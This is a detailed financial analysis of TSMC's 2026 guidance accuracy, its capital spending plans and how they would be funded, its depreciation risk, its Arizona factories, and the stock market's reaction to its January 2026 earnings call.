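More margin dilution is likely. Huang's fourth-quarter midpoint of 66% implies a further fall of 0.4 points, which he attributed to N2 and overseas factories. TSMC expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. N3 entered production in late 2022, and TSMC did not expect its margin to reach the company average until the second half of 2026. If N2 takes as long, it will hold the average down until about 2029, though by less as its costs fall. Meanwhile, dilution from overseas factories should widen to 3 to 4 points as more American factories start up.

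### How conservative is TSMC's guidance?

"We used to be conservative, you know that," Wei said in January, after repeating the 25% growth forecast. He may have meant that TSMC usually is conservative or that it no longer is. The record since then supports the first meaning, at least for revenue:

| Result compared with the midpoint of guidance | 4Q25 | 1Q26 | 2Q26 | 3Q26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +2.8% | +2.0% | +1.5% | +3.4% |
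| Gross margin (points) | +2.3 | +2.2 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Operating margin (points) | +4.0 | +3.1 | +2.8 | +1.7 |

Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* shows that revenue was also slightly above guidance in the third quarter of 2025. A range centered on TSMC's best estimate would be too low about half the time, so five misses in the same direction suggest deliberate caution. They are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be, because all five quarters belong to the same AI boom, and they are little help in predicting how the guidance would perform if customers began to cancel orders.

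The gross margin forecasts have become much more accurate, and the third quarter's was nearly right, so adding two points to the next one would now be a mistake. Operating margin has been more predictable because TSMC has overestimated its operating expenses. Its forecast midpoints implied expenses of 9% of revenue in each of the first three quarters of 2026, but they were about 8%. For the fourth quarter, TSMC lowered the implied figure to 8.5%. Analysts seem to have noticed, since 张 gives a market estimate of 58% for the fourth-quarter operating margin, half a point above TSMC's midpoint.

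Revenue has exceeded the midpoint of guidance by an average of 2.4% over the four quarters. If it beats the midpoint by the same percentage in the fourth quarter of 2026, that quarter's revenue would be about US$54.6 billion and the year's growth about 45%.

TSMC's October 2026 revenue of NT$586.89 billion does not yet show that the company will beat its guidance again. October was the strongest month of the fourth quarter in 2025, when it supplied 35.1% of the quarter's revenue. If it has the same share in 2026, the quarter's total will be about NT$1,671 billion, near the bottom of the range of NT$1,663 billion to NT$1,727 billion that 黃 calculated from TSMC's guidance. Tripling October's revenue gives NT$1,761 billion, which is above the range, but this assumes that November and December will match October on average.

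## Judging the US$52 billion to US$56 billion capital budget

In January 2026, TSMC planned to spend 27% to 37% more on factories and equipment than it had in 2025. The budget was ordinary relative to expected sales, and TSMC could pay for it from the cash its business was already generating. The larger risk was that demand might weaken before most of the new capacity arrived in 2028 or 2029, since its depreciation would reduce profit regardless. TSMC raised the budget to between US$60 billion and US$64 billion in July and kept it there in October.

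### The range and its split

TSMC's capital spending rose 37%, from US$29.8 billion in 2024 to US$40.9 billion in 2025. Some reports on the 2026 budget gave only the top of the range. The trading app Longport, for example, wrote that spending would "surge to $56 billion", 37% above 2025. The midpoint of the range, US$54 billion, is 32% above 2025, a smaller percentage increase than the year before.

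TSMC's 2025 capital spending fell within its budget range, both before and after the company narrowed it. According to Stock Alarm's transcript of an earlier call, TSMC raised the bottom of the range from US$38 billion to US$40 billion and kept the top at US$42 billion.

LSEG's transcript of the January call gives the split:

| Use | Share of budget | Amount at the midpoint (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
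| Advanced processes | 70% to 80% | 37.8 to 43.2 |
| Specialty processes, such as those for image sensors | About 10% | About 5.4 |
| Advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and other items | 10% to 20% | 5.4 to 10.8 |

The last row includes more than packaging. When Laura Chen of Citigroup suggested on the call that packaging's share had risen from about 10% to as much as 20%, Huang replied that the new figure also covered mask-making and other items. In July, Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs asked TSMC to report packaging separately. Wei declined because TSMC moves money to wherever it has a bottleneck, and by then it was also short of testing machines.

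### How aggressive was it?

Analysts usually judge a chipmaker's spending by its capital intensity, which is capital spending divided by revenue in the same year:

| | Capital spending (US$ billion) | Revenue (US$ billion) | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90.1 | 33% |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 122.4 | 33% |
| 2026, January forecasts | 52 to 56 | About 159 | 33% to 35% |
| 2026, October forecasts | 60 to 64 | About 176 | 34% to 36% |

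On this measure, TSMC planned to increase its spending roughly in line with its sales. But the 2026 ratio depended on a sales forecast. If TSMC's revenue had grown only 14%, the rate it expected for the industry, the January budget would have taken 37% to 40% of revenue. With no growth, it would have taken 42% to 46%.

The ratio also compares spending with sales that the spending barely affects, because the new factories open years later. It is useful for judging whether TSMC could afford the budget, but is little help in judging whether the company would need the factories.

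The 32% increase in spending will probably buy a smaller increase in capacity. Huang said in January that the equipment to make 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more for N2 than for N3, and will cost more again for A14, the node after N2. He gave no figures, but if capacity cost 25% more per wafer, for example, 32% more spending would buy only about 6% more capacity.

### Paying for it

Operating cash flow starts with profit before tax. TSMC adds back depreciation, because recording that cost takes no cash out of the company, and then subtracts tax payments and other items. For 2025, the figures in TSMC's management report, in billions of New Taiwan dollars, are:

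2,041.7 + 688.1 − 454.8 = 2,275.0

At the exchange rate TSMC assumed in January, the 2026 budget came to between NT$1,643 billion and NT$1,770 billion. Cash flow at its 2025 level would have covered all of it. TSMC had also promised dividends of at least NT$23 a share, or about NT$596 billion. Those dividends and the top of the budget range together would have exceeded 2025's cash flow by about NT$91 billion, or 3% of TSMC's cash and securities.

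Those holdings were NT$3,069 billion, or US$98 billion. TSMC also owed NT$1,033 billion, so it could spend about NT$2,036 billion and still cover its debts.

In practice, TSMC did not need its savings. The figures for 2026 below add up the rounded amounts that Huang gave on the three calls:

| NT$ billion | 2024 | 2025 | First nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 1,826 | 2,275 | 2,402 |
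| Capital spending | −956 | −1,272 | −1,290 |
| **Free cash flow** | **870** | **1,003** | **1,112** |
| Dividends paid | 363 | 467 | 442 |
| Cash and securities at the end of the period | 2,422 | 3,069 | About 4,000 |

In nine months, TSMC spent more on factories than in all of 2025 and still had more cash left over.

A single quarter's cash flow is a poor basis for judging the capital budget. TSMC's free cash flow fell to NT$139 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and rose to NT$369 billion in the fourth, although profit changed far less.

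### Depreciation, and what happens if sales stall

Huang forecast in January that depreciation would rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, mainly because of N2. In 2025, depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent charge for assets such as licences) was 18.1% of revenue. If the charge rose 18% and revenue rose 30%, its share would fall:

18.1% × 1.18 ÷ 1.30 = 16.4%

The difference would add about 1.7 percentage points to the operating margin. Depreciation's share of revenue falls whenever revenue grows faster than depreciation, even if revenue growth is below 30%.

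Depreciation lags behind capital spending. In 2025 it rose 3.8%, while capital spending in New Taiwan dollars rose 33%. TSMC starts depreciating a machine only when the machine is ready for use, and stops once it has charged the full cost. On the April call, Haas Liu of Bank of America noted that some equipment for N3, which started production in late 2022, would be fully depreciated by 2027. That implies a depreciation period of about five years.

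In 2025, TSMC spent 1.85 times as much on factories and equipment as it recorded in depreciation and amortisation. Nearly all of that spending eventually becomes depreciation, so annual depreciation was bound to rise for several years.

That is harmless while sales grow. 謝 (2026), in *台積電 2027 年資本支出可能上看 850 億美元，美銀維持買進、目標價 3,100 元*, summarises an August report in which Bank of America expected depreciation to grow by about 20% a year from 2026 to 2028. The table below starts from TSMC's January forecasts for 2026 and applies that rate to the next two years:

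| | Revenue (NT$ billion) | Depreciation and amortisation (NT$ billion) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3,809 | 688 | 18.1% |
| 2026, January forecasts | 4,952 | 812 | 16.4% |
| 2028, if sales grow 20% a year | 7,131 | 1,169 | 16.4% |
| 2028, if sales stay at the 2026 level | 4,952 | 1,169 | 23.6% |
| 2028, if sales fall 20% below the 2026 level | 3,961 | 1,169 | 29.5% |

If sales stalled, depreciation alone would cut the operating margin by about seven percentage points. If sales fell 20%, depreciation would cut it by about 13 points, and wages and other fixed costs would reduce it further. These estimates somewhat overstate the effect of the January budget, because they rely on a Bank of America forecast made after TSMC had raised its spending.

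Capital intensity would also rise if sales fell. Spending of US$54 billion would be 34% of revenue at the 2026 sales level, but 42% if sales were a fifth lower.

The threat to TSMC's finances would be smaller than the threat to its margins. At 60% of revenue, as in 2025, operating cash flow in 2026 would be about NT$2,960 billion. If sales then fell by a fifth and TSMC did not cut its other costs, cash flow would fall by about NT$990 billion, to NT$1,970 billion. That would pay for another US$54 billion of factories but leave TSMC about NT$335 billion short of what it needs to pay its dividend. TSMC could cover an annual shortfall of that size from its savings for years.

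TSMC could also cut its spending, for example by leaving a finished building empty and delaying the machines, but it could not cancel the depreciation on machines already in use. 謝 calls this an old problem of every chip cycle and says AI demand does not remove it. Bank of America itself was more optimistic, forecasting a gross margin above 60%.

### When the factories start producing

When Brett Simpson asked in January whether the new budget would balance supply and demand in 2027, Wei said it would add only "a little bit" to output that year. Because a factory takes two to three years to build, TSMC was looking at supply for 2028 and 2029.

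On the April call, Wei added that a finished factory takes another one to two years to reach high output. A factory begun in early 2026 would therefore open between early 2028 and early 2029 and reach high output between 2029 and 2031.

Part of the budget adds capacity sooner because it buys machines for existing buildings. That share seems to be growing. According to 謝, buildings and clean rooms made up 35% of the spending TSMC's board had approved in the previous 12 months, compared with an average of 47% in 2024 and 2025.

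#### "Capacity", not "CapEx"

TSMC corrected "CapEx" to "capacity" in Wei's forecast for 2028 and 2029, which changes the plan he described. More capacity in those years results from money spent in 2026 and 2027. More capital spending in 2028 and 2029 would instead fund another round of factories, with most of their output arriving after 2030.

The confusion began on the call, when Bruce Lu took Wei to mean that capital spending would be meaningfully higher in 2028 and 2029. Jeff Su, TSMC's head of investor relations, explained that Wei was referring to how long new capacity takes to come online.

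Huang said capital spending over the next three years (2026 to 2028) would be "significantly higher" than the US$101 billion of the previous three.

#### Getting more from existing factories

Wei said TSMC would concentrate on productivity in 2026 and 2027. Small gains are valuable at its size. TSMC shipped 15.0 million wafers in 2025, so a 1% increase in output would have added about 150,000 wafers, worth roughly US$1 billion at that year's average revenue per wafer.

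Besides converting N5 lines to N3, TSMC said in April that it would wind down two older factories, which process smaller wafers, and use the space to support its newest technologies.

Each line converted to N3 makes fewer N5 wafers, but N5 sales have kept growing so far. N5's share of wafer revenue fell from 35% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 28% in the third quarter of 2026, while N3's rose from 28% to 33%. If wafer revenue grew in line with total revenue, N3 revenue rose by about 63% in US dollars and N5 revenue by about 11%. TSMC has not said how much of the N3 increase came from converted lines.

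These measures were not enough. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node that has reached its target, but in April it announced a plan for three more N3 factories, according to LSEG's transcript. In October it added a fourth. Two are in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with production planned for the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028. The others are the second factories in Arizona and Japan, planned for 2027 and 2028.

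By building N3 factories this late, TSMC is relying on customers to keep using the node after newer ones arrive. Sunny Lin observed in January that TSMC's nodes now earn more revenue in their fourth or fifth year of mass production, whereas they used to peak in the second or third. That pattern makes the decision less risky than it once would have been.

### Arizona

Wei also announced faster expansion in Arizona on the January call. The later information below comes from 謝, TSMC's July transcript and 张's text of the October call:

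| | January 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| First factory | In high-volume production since late 2024 | Sales of about NT$45 billion in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Second factory | Building complete; production planned for the second half of 2027 | TSMC is installing machines; production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third factory | Construction under way | No new date in the October prepared remarks |
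| Fourth factory and first packaging plant | TSMC was applying for permits | No new date in the October prepared remarks |
| Second piece of land | TSMC had just bought it | In July, TSMC announced at least four more factories, including packaging plants |

Wei said in April that TSMC had bought the land because it needed space for more factories. In July, the company announced another US$100 billion for them, which raised the planned total for Arizona to US$265 billion. That total is not part of any one year's budget. When two analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said it would depend on the market and on customers. TSMC has said that Arizona will eventually hold around 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips, but Wei did not say when.

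Early results from Arizona are better than many investors feared. Bank of America estimated that the operation had a net margin of about 38% in the second quarter, excluding subsidies, compared with −90% in 2025 and about 50% for TSMC as a whole. Arizona supplies about 4% of TSMC's sales. Depreciation on the second factory's machines will begin when they enter use, and TSMC still expects its overseas factories to lower its margins for years.

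In October, Wei said TSMC was also evaluating sites outside Arizona, including Texas. 张's article gives two counts of the company's building projects, nearly 25 in the summary and nearly 20 in the text of the call. The smaller number fits Wei's breakdown of 13 factories in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

### How the budget changed during 2026

| Date | Budget for 2026 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| 15 January | 52 to 56 |
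| 16 April | "Towards the high end" of 52 to 56 |
| 16 July | 60 to 64, with the same split |
| 15 October | 60 to 64 |

Press reports in October of a budget of "up to US$64 billion" quoted the top of a range that was already three months old. 张's text of the call confirms that TSMC only repeated that range, so Focus Taiwan's headline, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), is accurate.

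Wei attributed the July increase mainly to demand, which kept rising as customers pressed for capacity. He also cited inflation: "Now we buy the tools with inflation price." Some of the additional US$8 billion will therefore go to higher prices rather than more capacity, though TSMC did not say how much. The investment research firm Morningstar saw the increase as a response to cloud companies' larger budgets for 2027, and thought it eased worries about how long AI growth would last. *TSMC postQ* (Qasim and Tyagi, 2026) reported that the higher spending hurt sentiment even as analysts raised their forecasts.

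TSMC may still miss the new range. It spent US$11.1 billion, US$15.7 billion and US$13.8 billion in the first three quarters, a total of US$40.6 billion. To reach even US$60 billion, it would have to spend US$19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 24% more than in the second quarter, which was the highest of the three. A low figure in January 2027 may just mean that some payments moved into the new year.

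The revised budget also falls short of the standard Huang set in April, when he told Sunny Lin that revenue would keep growing faster than capital spending if TSMC did its job right. On the October forecasts, capital spending will grow by 47% to 56% in 2026 and revenue by about 44%, even though sales have been far better than expected. Huang was talking about several years, so one year does not disprove his statement, and capital intensity has risen only slightly.

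#### What TSMC and analysts expect for 2027

TSMC said in October that it was too early to give a figure for any year after 2026, but Wei had said of the budget in July, "you bet that will continue to increase".

Analysts have been raising their forecasts of TSMC's 2027 capital spending. In August, Bank of America forecast US$78 billion, compared with a consensus of US$75 billion. In October, 张 reported forecasts of US$85 billion from Goldman Sachs and US$90 billion from UBS, and 金融界's *德银点评台积电(TSM.US)财报* (2026) reported one of US$84 billion from Deutsche Bank. By November, Bank of America's forecast was US$83 billion and the consensus was about US$80 billion, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*.

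These estimates make the three-year total of US$200 billion that Lu proposed in January look modest. Huang would not give a number. If TSMC spends US$62 billion in 2026 and US$80 billion in 2027, it will need to spend only US$58 billion in 2028 to reach US$200 billion.

Bank of America bases its estimate partly on the amounts that TSMC's board approves each quarter, which are easy to confuse with the yearly budget. On 10 November, the board approved about US$40.93 billion, which 钛媒体's *台积电批准409亿美元资本预算，用于长期产能扩张* calls a capital budget. The amount is almost identical to the US$40.90 billion that TSMC spent in all of 2025, but an approval can cover several years of spending, and this one included research equipment and other items for 2027. Bank of America calculated that approvals in 2026 were 116% higher than in 2025. Actual spending is growing about half as fast, which leaves much of the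 approved money for later years.

The board's approvals also use different categories from the yearly budget, with factory construction listed separately. Bank of America put advanced wafer production at 56% of the November approval, well below the 70% to 80% in the yearly budget, but because the categories differ, the gap does not show a shift away from advanced chips.

If TSMC spent US$80 billion in 2027, its revenue would have to grow 29% that year to keep capital intensity from rising. If it spent US$90 billion, revenue would have to grow 45%. If sales instead fell by a fifth from their 2026 level, spending US$80 billion would leave TSMC about NT$0.9 trillion a year short after dividends, under the same assumptions as before. That is nearly three times the shortfall under the January budget. TSMC could cover it for a few years from its roughly NT$4 trillion in cash and securities, but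 it would have a much stronger reason to stop building.

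## Measuring the market reaction

TSMC's ADRs closed 4.44% higher in New York on 15 January 2026, and its Taipei shares rose 2.96% the next day to a record NT$1,740. Several chip-equipment makers gained more than TSMC because its capital budget was well above what analysts had expected. The rally began on 15 January, hours before the United States and Taiwan announced a trade deal.

### Taipei reacted last

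According to LSEG's transcript, the call began at 06:00 GMT (14:00 in Taipei), half an hour after the local stock market closed. Qin's report of the results came out six minutes later. Investors in Europe and New York could therefore trade on the news for a full day before Taipei reopened.

| Taipei time | New York time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January, 13:30 | 15 January, 00:30 | Taipei closes, with TSMC at NT$1,690 |
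| 14:00 | 01:00 | TSMC's call begins |
| 16:58 | 03:58 | Equipment maker ASML is up about 5% in Europe |
| 22:30 | 09:30 | New York opens |
| 16 January, 00:11 | 11:11 | TSMC's ADRs are up 6.6% |
| 03:24 | 14:24 | First report of the trade deal |
| 05:00 | 16:00 | New York closes, with the ADRs up 4.44% |
| 13:30 | 16 January, 00:30 | Taipei closes, with TSMC up 2.96% |

The gains in New York and Taipei largely reflect the same news, so adding them together would count it twice. They are also measured from different starting points. Taiwan News reported that TSMC's Taipei shares fell 1.17% on 15 January while investors waited for the call. At the close on 16 January, the shares were only 1.8% above their 14 January close of about NT$1,710.

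The ADRs also cost more than the shares they represent. Each ADR represents five shares, so its price of $341.64 equals about NT$2,157 per share, 24% more than the Taipei price. Investors cannot freely turn ordinary shares into ADRs, so this gap can persist and the two prices can rise by different percentages.

TSMC makes up over 40% of the Taipei market's total value. On 16 January, the Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, rose 598 points to a record close. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex up almost 2% as TSMC boosted by strong results* (2026) attributes about 400 of those points to TSMC.

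### Intraday and closing prices

The 6.6% figure comes from Schaeffer's *AI Stock Hits Record Highs After Blowout Earnings Report* (2026), published at 11:11 a.m. New York time. By the close, the gain had shrunk by more than two percentage points. Premarket prices are even less reliable, because few people trade before the New York market opens.

The table below compares prices at 9:45 with closing prices. The 9:45 figures are from Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Stocks Rise Across the Board on Strong TSMC Earnings*. The closing figures are from Newsday (2026), Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) and Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor and Financial Stocks Lead Broad Gains*.

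| New York, 15 January | During the day | Close |
|---|---|---|
| KLA (equipment) | | +7.7% |
| Applied Materials (equipment) | | +5.7% |
| ASML, US-listed shares (equipment) | | +5.4% |
| **TSMC ADRs** | **+6.6% at 11:11** | **+4.4%** |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | +2.9% at 9:45 | +2.1% |
| AMD (processors and AI chips) | +5.0% at 9:45 | +1.9% |
| Micron (memory) | +3.5% at 9:45 | +1.0% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | +3.9% at its high | +1.8% |
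| S&P 500 | +0.6% at 9:45 | +0.3% |

AMD closed with less than half of TSMC's gain, but comparing AMD's early gain with TSMC's closing gain would make AMD's rise look larger. A Bloomingbit summary lists Nvidia among shares that rose "around 5%", more than twice Nvidia's closing gain.

### Why equipment makers gained more

ASML, Applied Materials and KLA make chipmaking machines, so part of TSMC's capital budget becomes their sales. Analysts polled by the data company Visible Alpha expected TSMC's 2026 capital spending to be US$46 billion on average, according to RTÉ's *ASML tops $500 billion market cap as TSMC plans to spend more*. RTÉ's figure of "up to 21%" more than this consensus applies only to the top of TSMC's budget range. The midpoint was 17% above the consensus and the bottom 13%.

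The midpoint of the budget exceeded the consensus by US$8 billion, but only part of that will go to machines. If buildings and clean rooms took 47%, as they did in the board's approvals for 2024 and 2025, a little over US$4 billion would be left for everything else, including machines from all of TSMC's suppliers.

Yet ASML's market value alone rose by about US$25 billion that morning. It passed US$500 billion for the first time and stood at around US$515 billion at 08:58 GMT, according to *ASML tops $500 billion market cap as TSMC results ignite semis rally* (Marchandon, 2026). One year's extra orders from TSMC cannot justify an increase of that size. But if investors value a company at 30 times its yearly profit, each extra dollar of profit they expect to recur adds $30 to its market value. Citi's analysts told clients that TSMC's plans strengthened ASML's outlook for 2027 and beyond, while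 ASML itself forecast slow growth for 2026, or flat sales at worst.

Some of the equipment makers' gains had other causes. Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley both upgraded KLA that day, so its 7.7% rise is a poor measure of TSMC's influence. ASML had already gained well over 10% in January before TSMC's results, helped by memory makers' expansion plans.

TSMC's customers gained less than the equipment makers. Nvidia rose 2.1%, but it had fallen 1.4% the day before, so it was up only 0.7% over the two days. The difference makes sense because an equipment maker can receive orders from a larger budget within months, while Nvidia must wait until about 2028 for most of the additional chips. Alphabet, a large cloud company, fell 0.9%, although a one-day fall in a company that size can have many causes.

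### The trade deal came in the afternoon

The deal would cut the US tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, Taiwan Clinch Deal to Cut Tariffs, Boost Chip Investment* (2026). Taiwanese companies would invest at least US$250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI.

The timing of the trade deal announcement helps separate its effect from that of the results. A local broadcaster's website carries the Reuters report by Shakil and Martinez (2026), *US, Taiwan reach trade deal focused on semiconductors, Commerce Department says*, marked 1:24 p.m. with no time zone. Marchandon's report on the same site is marked 3:13 a.m. but quotes a share price from 3:58 a.m. in New York, so the site's clock must be behind New York's, and US Central time fits best. That puts Shakil and Martinez's report at about 2:24 p.m. in New York. MLex's *US, Taiwan sign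 semiconductor trade deal* (2026) lists the official statement at 3:13 p.m., so the announcement came no later than that.

TSMC's ADRs were already up 6.6% three hours before the deal was announced, and ASML had reached its record before New York opened. The announcement cannot explain either rise, though some investors may have expected a deal.

The deal may have contributed to the afternoon's fall. Briefing.com noted that chip shares fell around the time Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that chip companies without US production would probably face a 100% tariff. Briefing.com also thought investors were due to take profits, because the chip index had risen more than 12% since the start of the year. Schaeffer's *Stocks Finish Higher as Chip, Bank Stocks Drive Optimism* (2026), by contrast, lists the deal among the day's good news.

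Investors in Taipei learned of both the results and the deal before trading resumed, so the effects of the two cannot be separated by timing there. Alex Huang, an analyst at Mega International Investment Services, cited both as reasons for the rise on 16 January. He said the lower tariff had also pleased machinery companies, and shares of the machinery company Hiwin Technologies rose 3%. Trading in Europe and morning trading in New York therefore provide the clearest evidence of how investors reacted to TSMC's results.

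#### What the deal meant for TSMC

The 15% rate matters less to TSMC than the separate rules for chips, which reward it for building in Arizona. The US Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* describes quotas for imports exempt from future "Section 232" duties, which the United States imposes on national-security grounds. A Taiwanese company building US capacity for 100,000 wafers a year could import the equivalent of 250,000 without those duties during the approved construction period, and 150,000 once the factory was complete.

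Much of the investment pledge was not new. According to The Edge Singapore, Lutnick said the US$250 billion included the US$165 billion TSMC had already promised. That leaves US$85 billion from all Taiwanese companies. Some reports gave a total of US$500 billion, but half of that was credit guarantees, which support borrowing and are not investments.

The deal also raised fears in Taiwan that its chip industry would move abroad. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun called it an "extension and expansion" of the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026).

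### Was 4.4% a large move?

TSMC's ADRs rose 2.7 percentage points more than the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks US-listed chip companies. That difference probably understates the effect of the results, because the index includes TSMC and its suppliers and rose partly on the same news.

The ADRs lost about 2% between 11:11 and the close, and the index also lost about 2% from its high. Investors were selling chip shares in general that afternoon, which suggests they had not changed their minds about TSMC's results.

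The rise was large by the standard of recent results days. Options AI lists one-day moves of +3.9%, 0.0%, +3.4% and −1.6% for the previous four. Their average size, ignoring direction, is 2.2%, half of January's move. (The site also gives an average of 3.87%, which does not match those four and may cover a longer period.)

Option prices reflect how much movement traders expect. Moomoo's *TSMC Q4 Preview*, from three days before the results, gives a yearly implied volatility of 43%. This equates to a typical daily move of 2.7% (43% divided by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year). Comparing 2.7% with the actual move of 4.4% would exaggerate the surprise, because the 43% rate averages ordinary days with the results day, when traders expect a much bigger move.

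On the morning after the call, Schaeffer's put implied volatility at 37% and described it as low for TSMC. Implied volatility normally falls once results are out, so the figure does not show that traders had been calm beforehand. Moomoo had found unusually heavy demand for options that protect against a fall in the share price.

### What investors changed their minds about

In *Add Some Good Tech News, and Up We Go*, Sosnick (2026) argued that the capital budget, not the profit beat, had lifted the shares. He pointed out that 75% to 85% of large companies beat the earnings consensus in a typical quarter, so a beat alone seldom causes a rally. TSMC's ADRs fell in October 2025 even though earnings were above forecasts, which supports his argument.

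Like the budget, TSMC's revenue forecast was a surprise. The company forecast growth of close to 30% in 2026, while Moomoo put the consensus at about 25%. The difference implied about 4% more revenue for the year, which would be enough to justify a 3% to 4% rise in the share price if profit increased in proportion. The equipment makers' gains are good evidence that investors cared about the budget, but they do not show how much of TSMC's own rise came from it.

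The rise in TSMC's Taipei shares added about NT$1.3 trillion to its market value, nearly 50 times the amount by which quarterly profit exceeded the SmartEstimate. Investors were therefore mainly revising their expectations for later years.

Investors had also expected good news. The ADRs had gained about 7% in 2026 before the results, more than they gained on the day. On 6 January, Focus Taiwan reported a record close of NT$1,705 as investors bet on a positive earnings call. Moomoo noted that equipment shares had been rising partly on hopes of a larger TSMC budget. Many investors were probably expecting a budget above the published estimate of US$46 billion, so the one-day moves reflect only part of the rise in expectations over the month.

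A one-day rise shows that investors became more optimistic, but it is weak evidence that AI demand will last. Investors got their new information about demand largely from Wei and Wendell Huang, so the higher price does not independently confirm what the two men said. In a bubble, investors who shared the cloud companies' optimism would also have bid up TSMC's shares.

#### Analysts' readings

Most analysts were positive. Morningstar's *Taiwan Semiconductor earnings* raised its estimate of the ADR's fair value to $428, 25% above the closing price. Citi expected TSMC's revenue to reach at least US$300 billion in 2030, according to Qin. Han Dieperink of Aureus, an investment firm that owns ASML shares, told RTÉ that the market had "underestimated again" the demand for AI.

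Hargreaves Lansdown liked the company but called its valuation "a little lofty" and warned of tension between Taiwan and China. At NT$1,740, TSMC's shares cost about 26 times its 2025 earnings per share. TheStreet Pro's *What AI Bubble?* described the budget as very good news for equipment makers but added that the risk of overcapacity grows as AI growth slows. That warning is more notable because the writers owned Nvidia shares.

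About a week after the results, Baratte, who writes the TechStock01 newsletter, found that analysts' consensus forecast had risen only modestly.

### How long the gain lasted

TSMC's Taipei shares kept the gain through a sharp fall in world markets the following week:

| Date | Close (NT$) | Change from 15 January |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | 1,690 | |
| 16 January | 1,740 | +3.0% |
| 19 January | 1,760 | +4.1% |
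| 21 January | 1,740 | +3.0% |
| 28 January | 1,820 | +7.7% |

TSMC's shares reached NT$1,780 during trading on 19 January. In Focus Taiwan's *New TSMC high pushes Taiwan shares to record close* (2026), analyst Tsai Ming-han said the shares had often paused after earnings calls until new good news arrived. On 21 January they fell 2%, after President Trump threatened European countries with tariffs over Greenland and the S&P 500 lost 2.1%. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares crash amid Trump's tariff threats over Greenland* (2026) shows that the fall only returned the shares to their 16 January close.

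Foreign institutions bought a net NT$39.9 billion of Taiwanese shares on 16 January, then sold NT$44.1 billion on 21 January. By 28 January, private investors were the main buyers, Alex Huang told Focus Taiwan. He linked that day's rise to optimism about the US earnings season, with Microsoft and Meta about to report. The 7.7% gain since 15 January therefore does not measure the reaction to TSMC's results.

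Comparisons over longer periods reflect even more news. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex ends at new high as TSMC smashes closing records on AI* (2026) reports that TSMC's shares set another closing record on 22 June. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close up 0.3%* (2026) reports that the Taiex closed at 47,111 on 16 October. That was 50% above its close on 16 January, but TSMC had raised its 2026 growth forecast three times between those dates.
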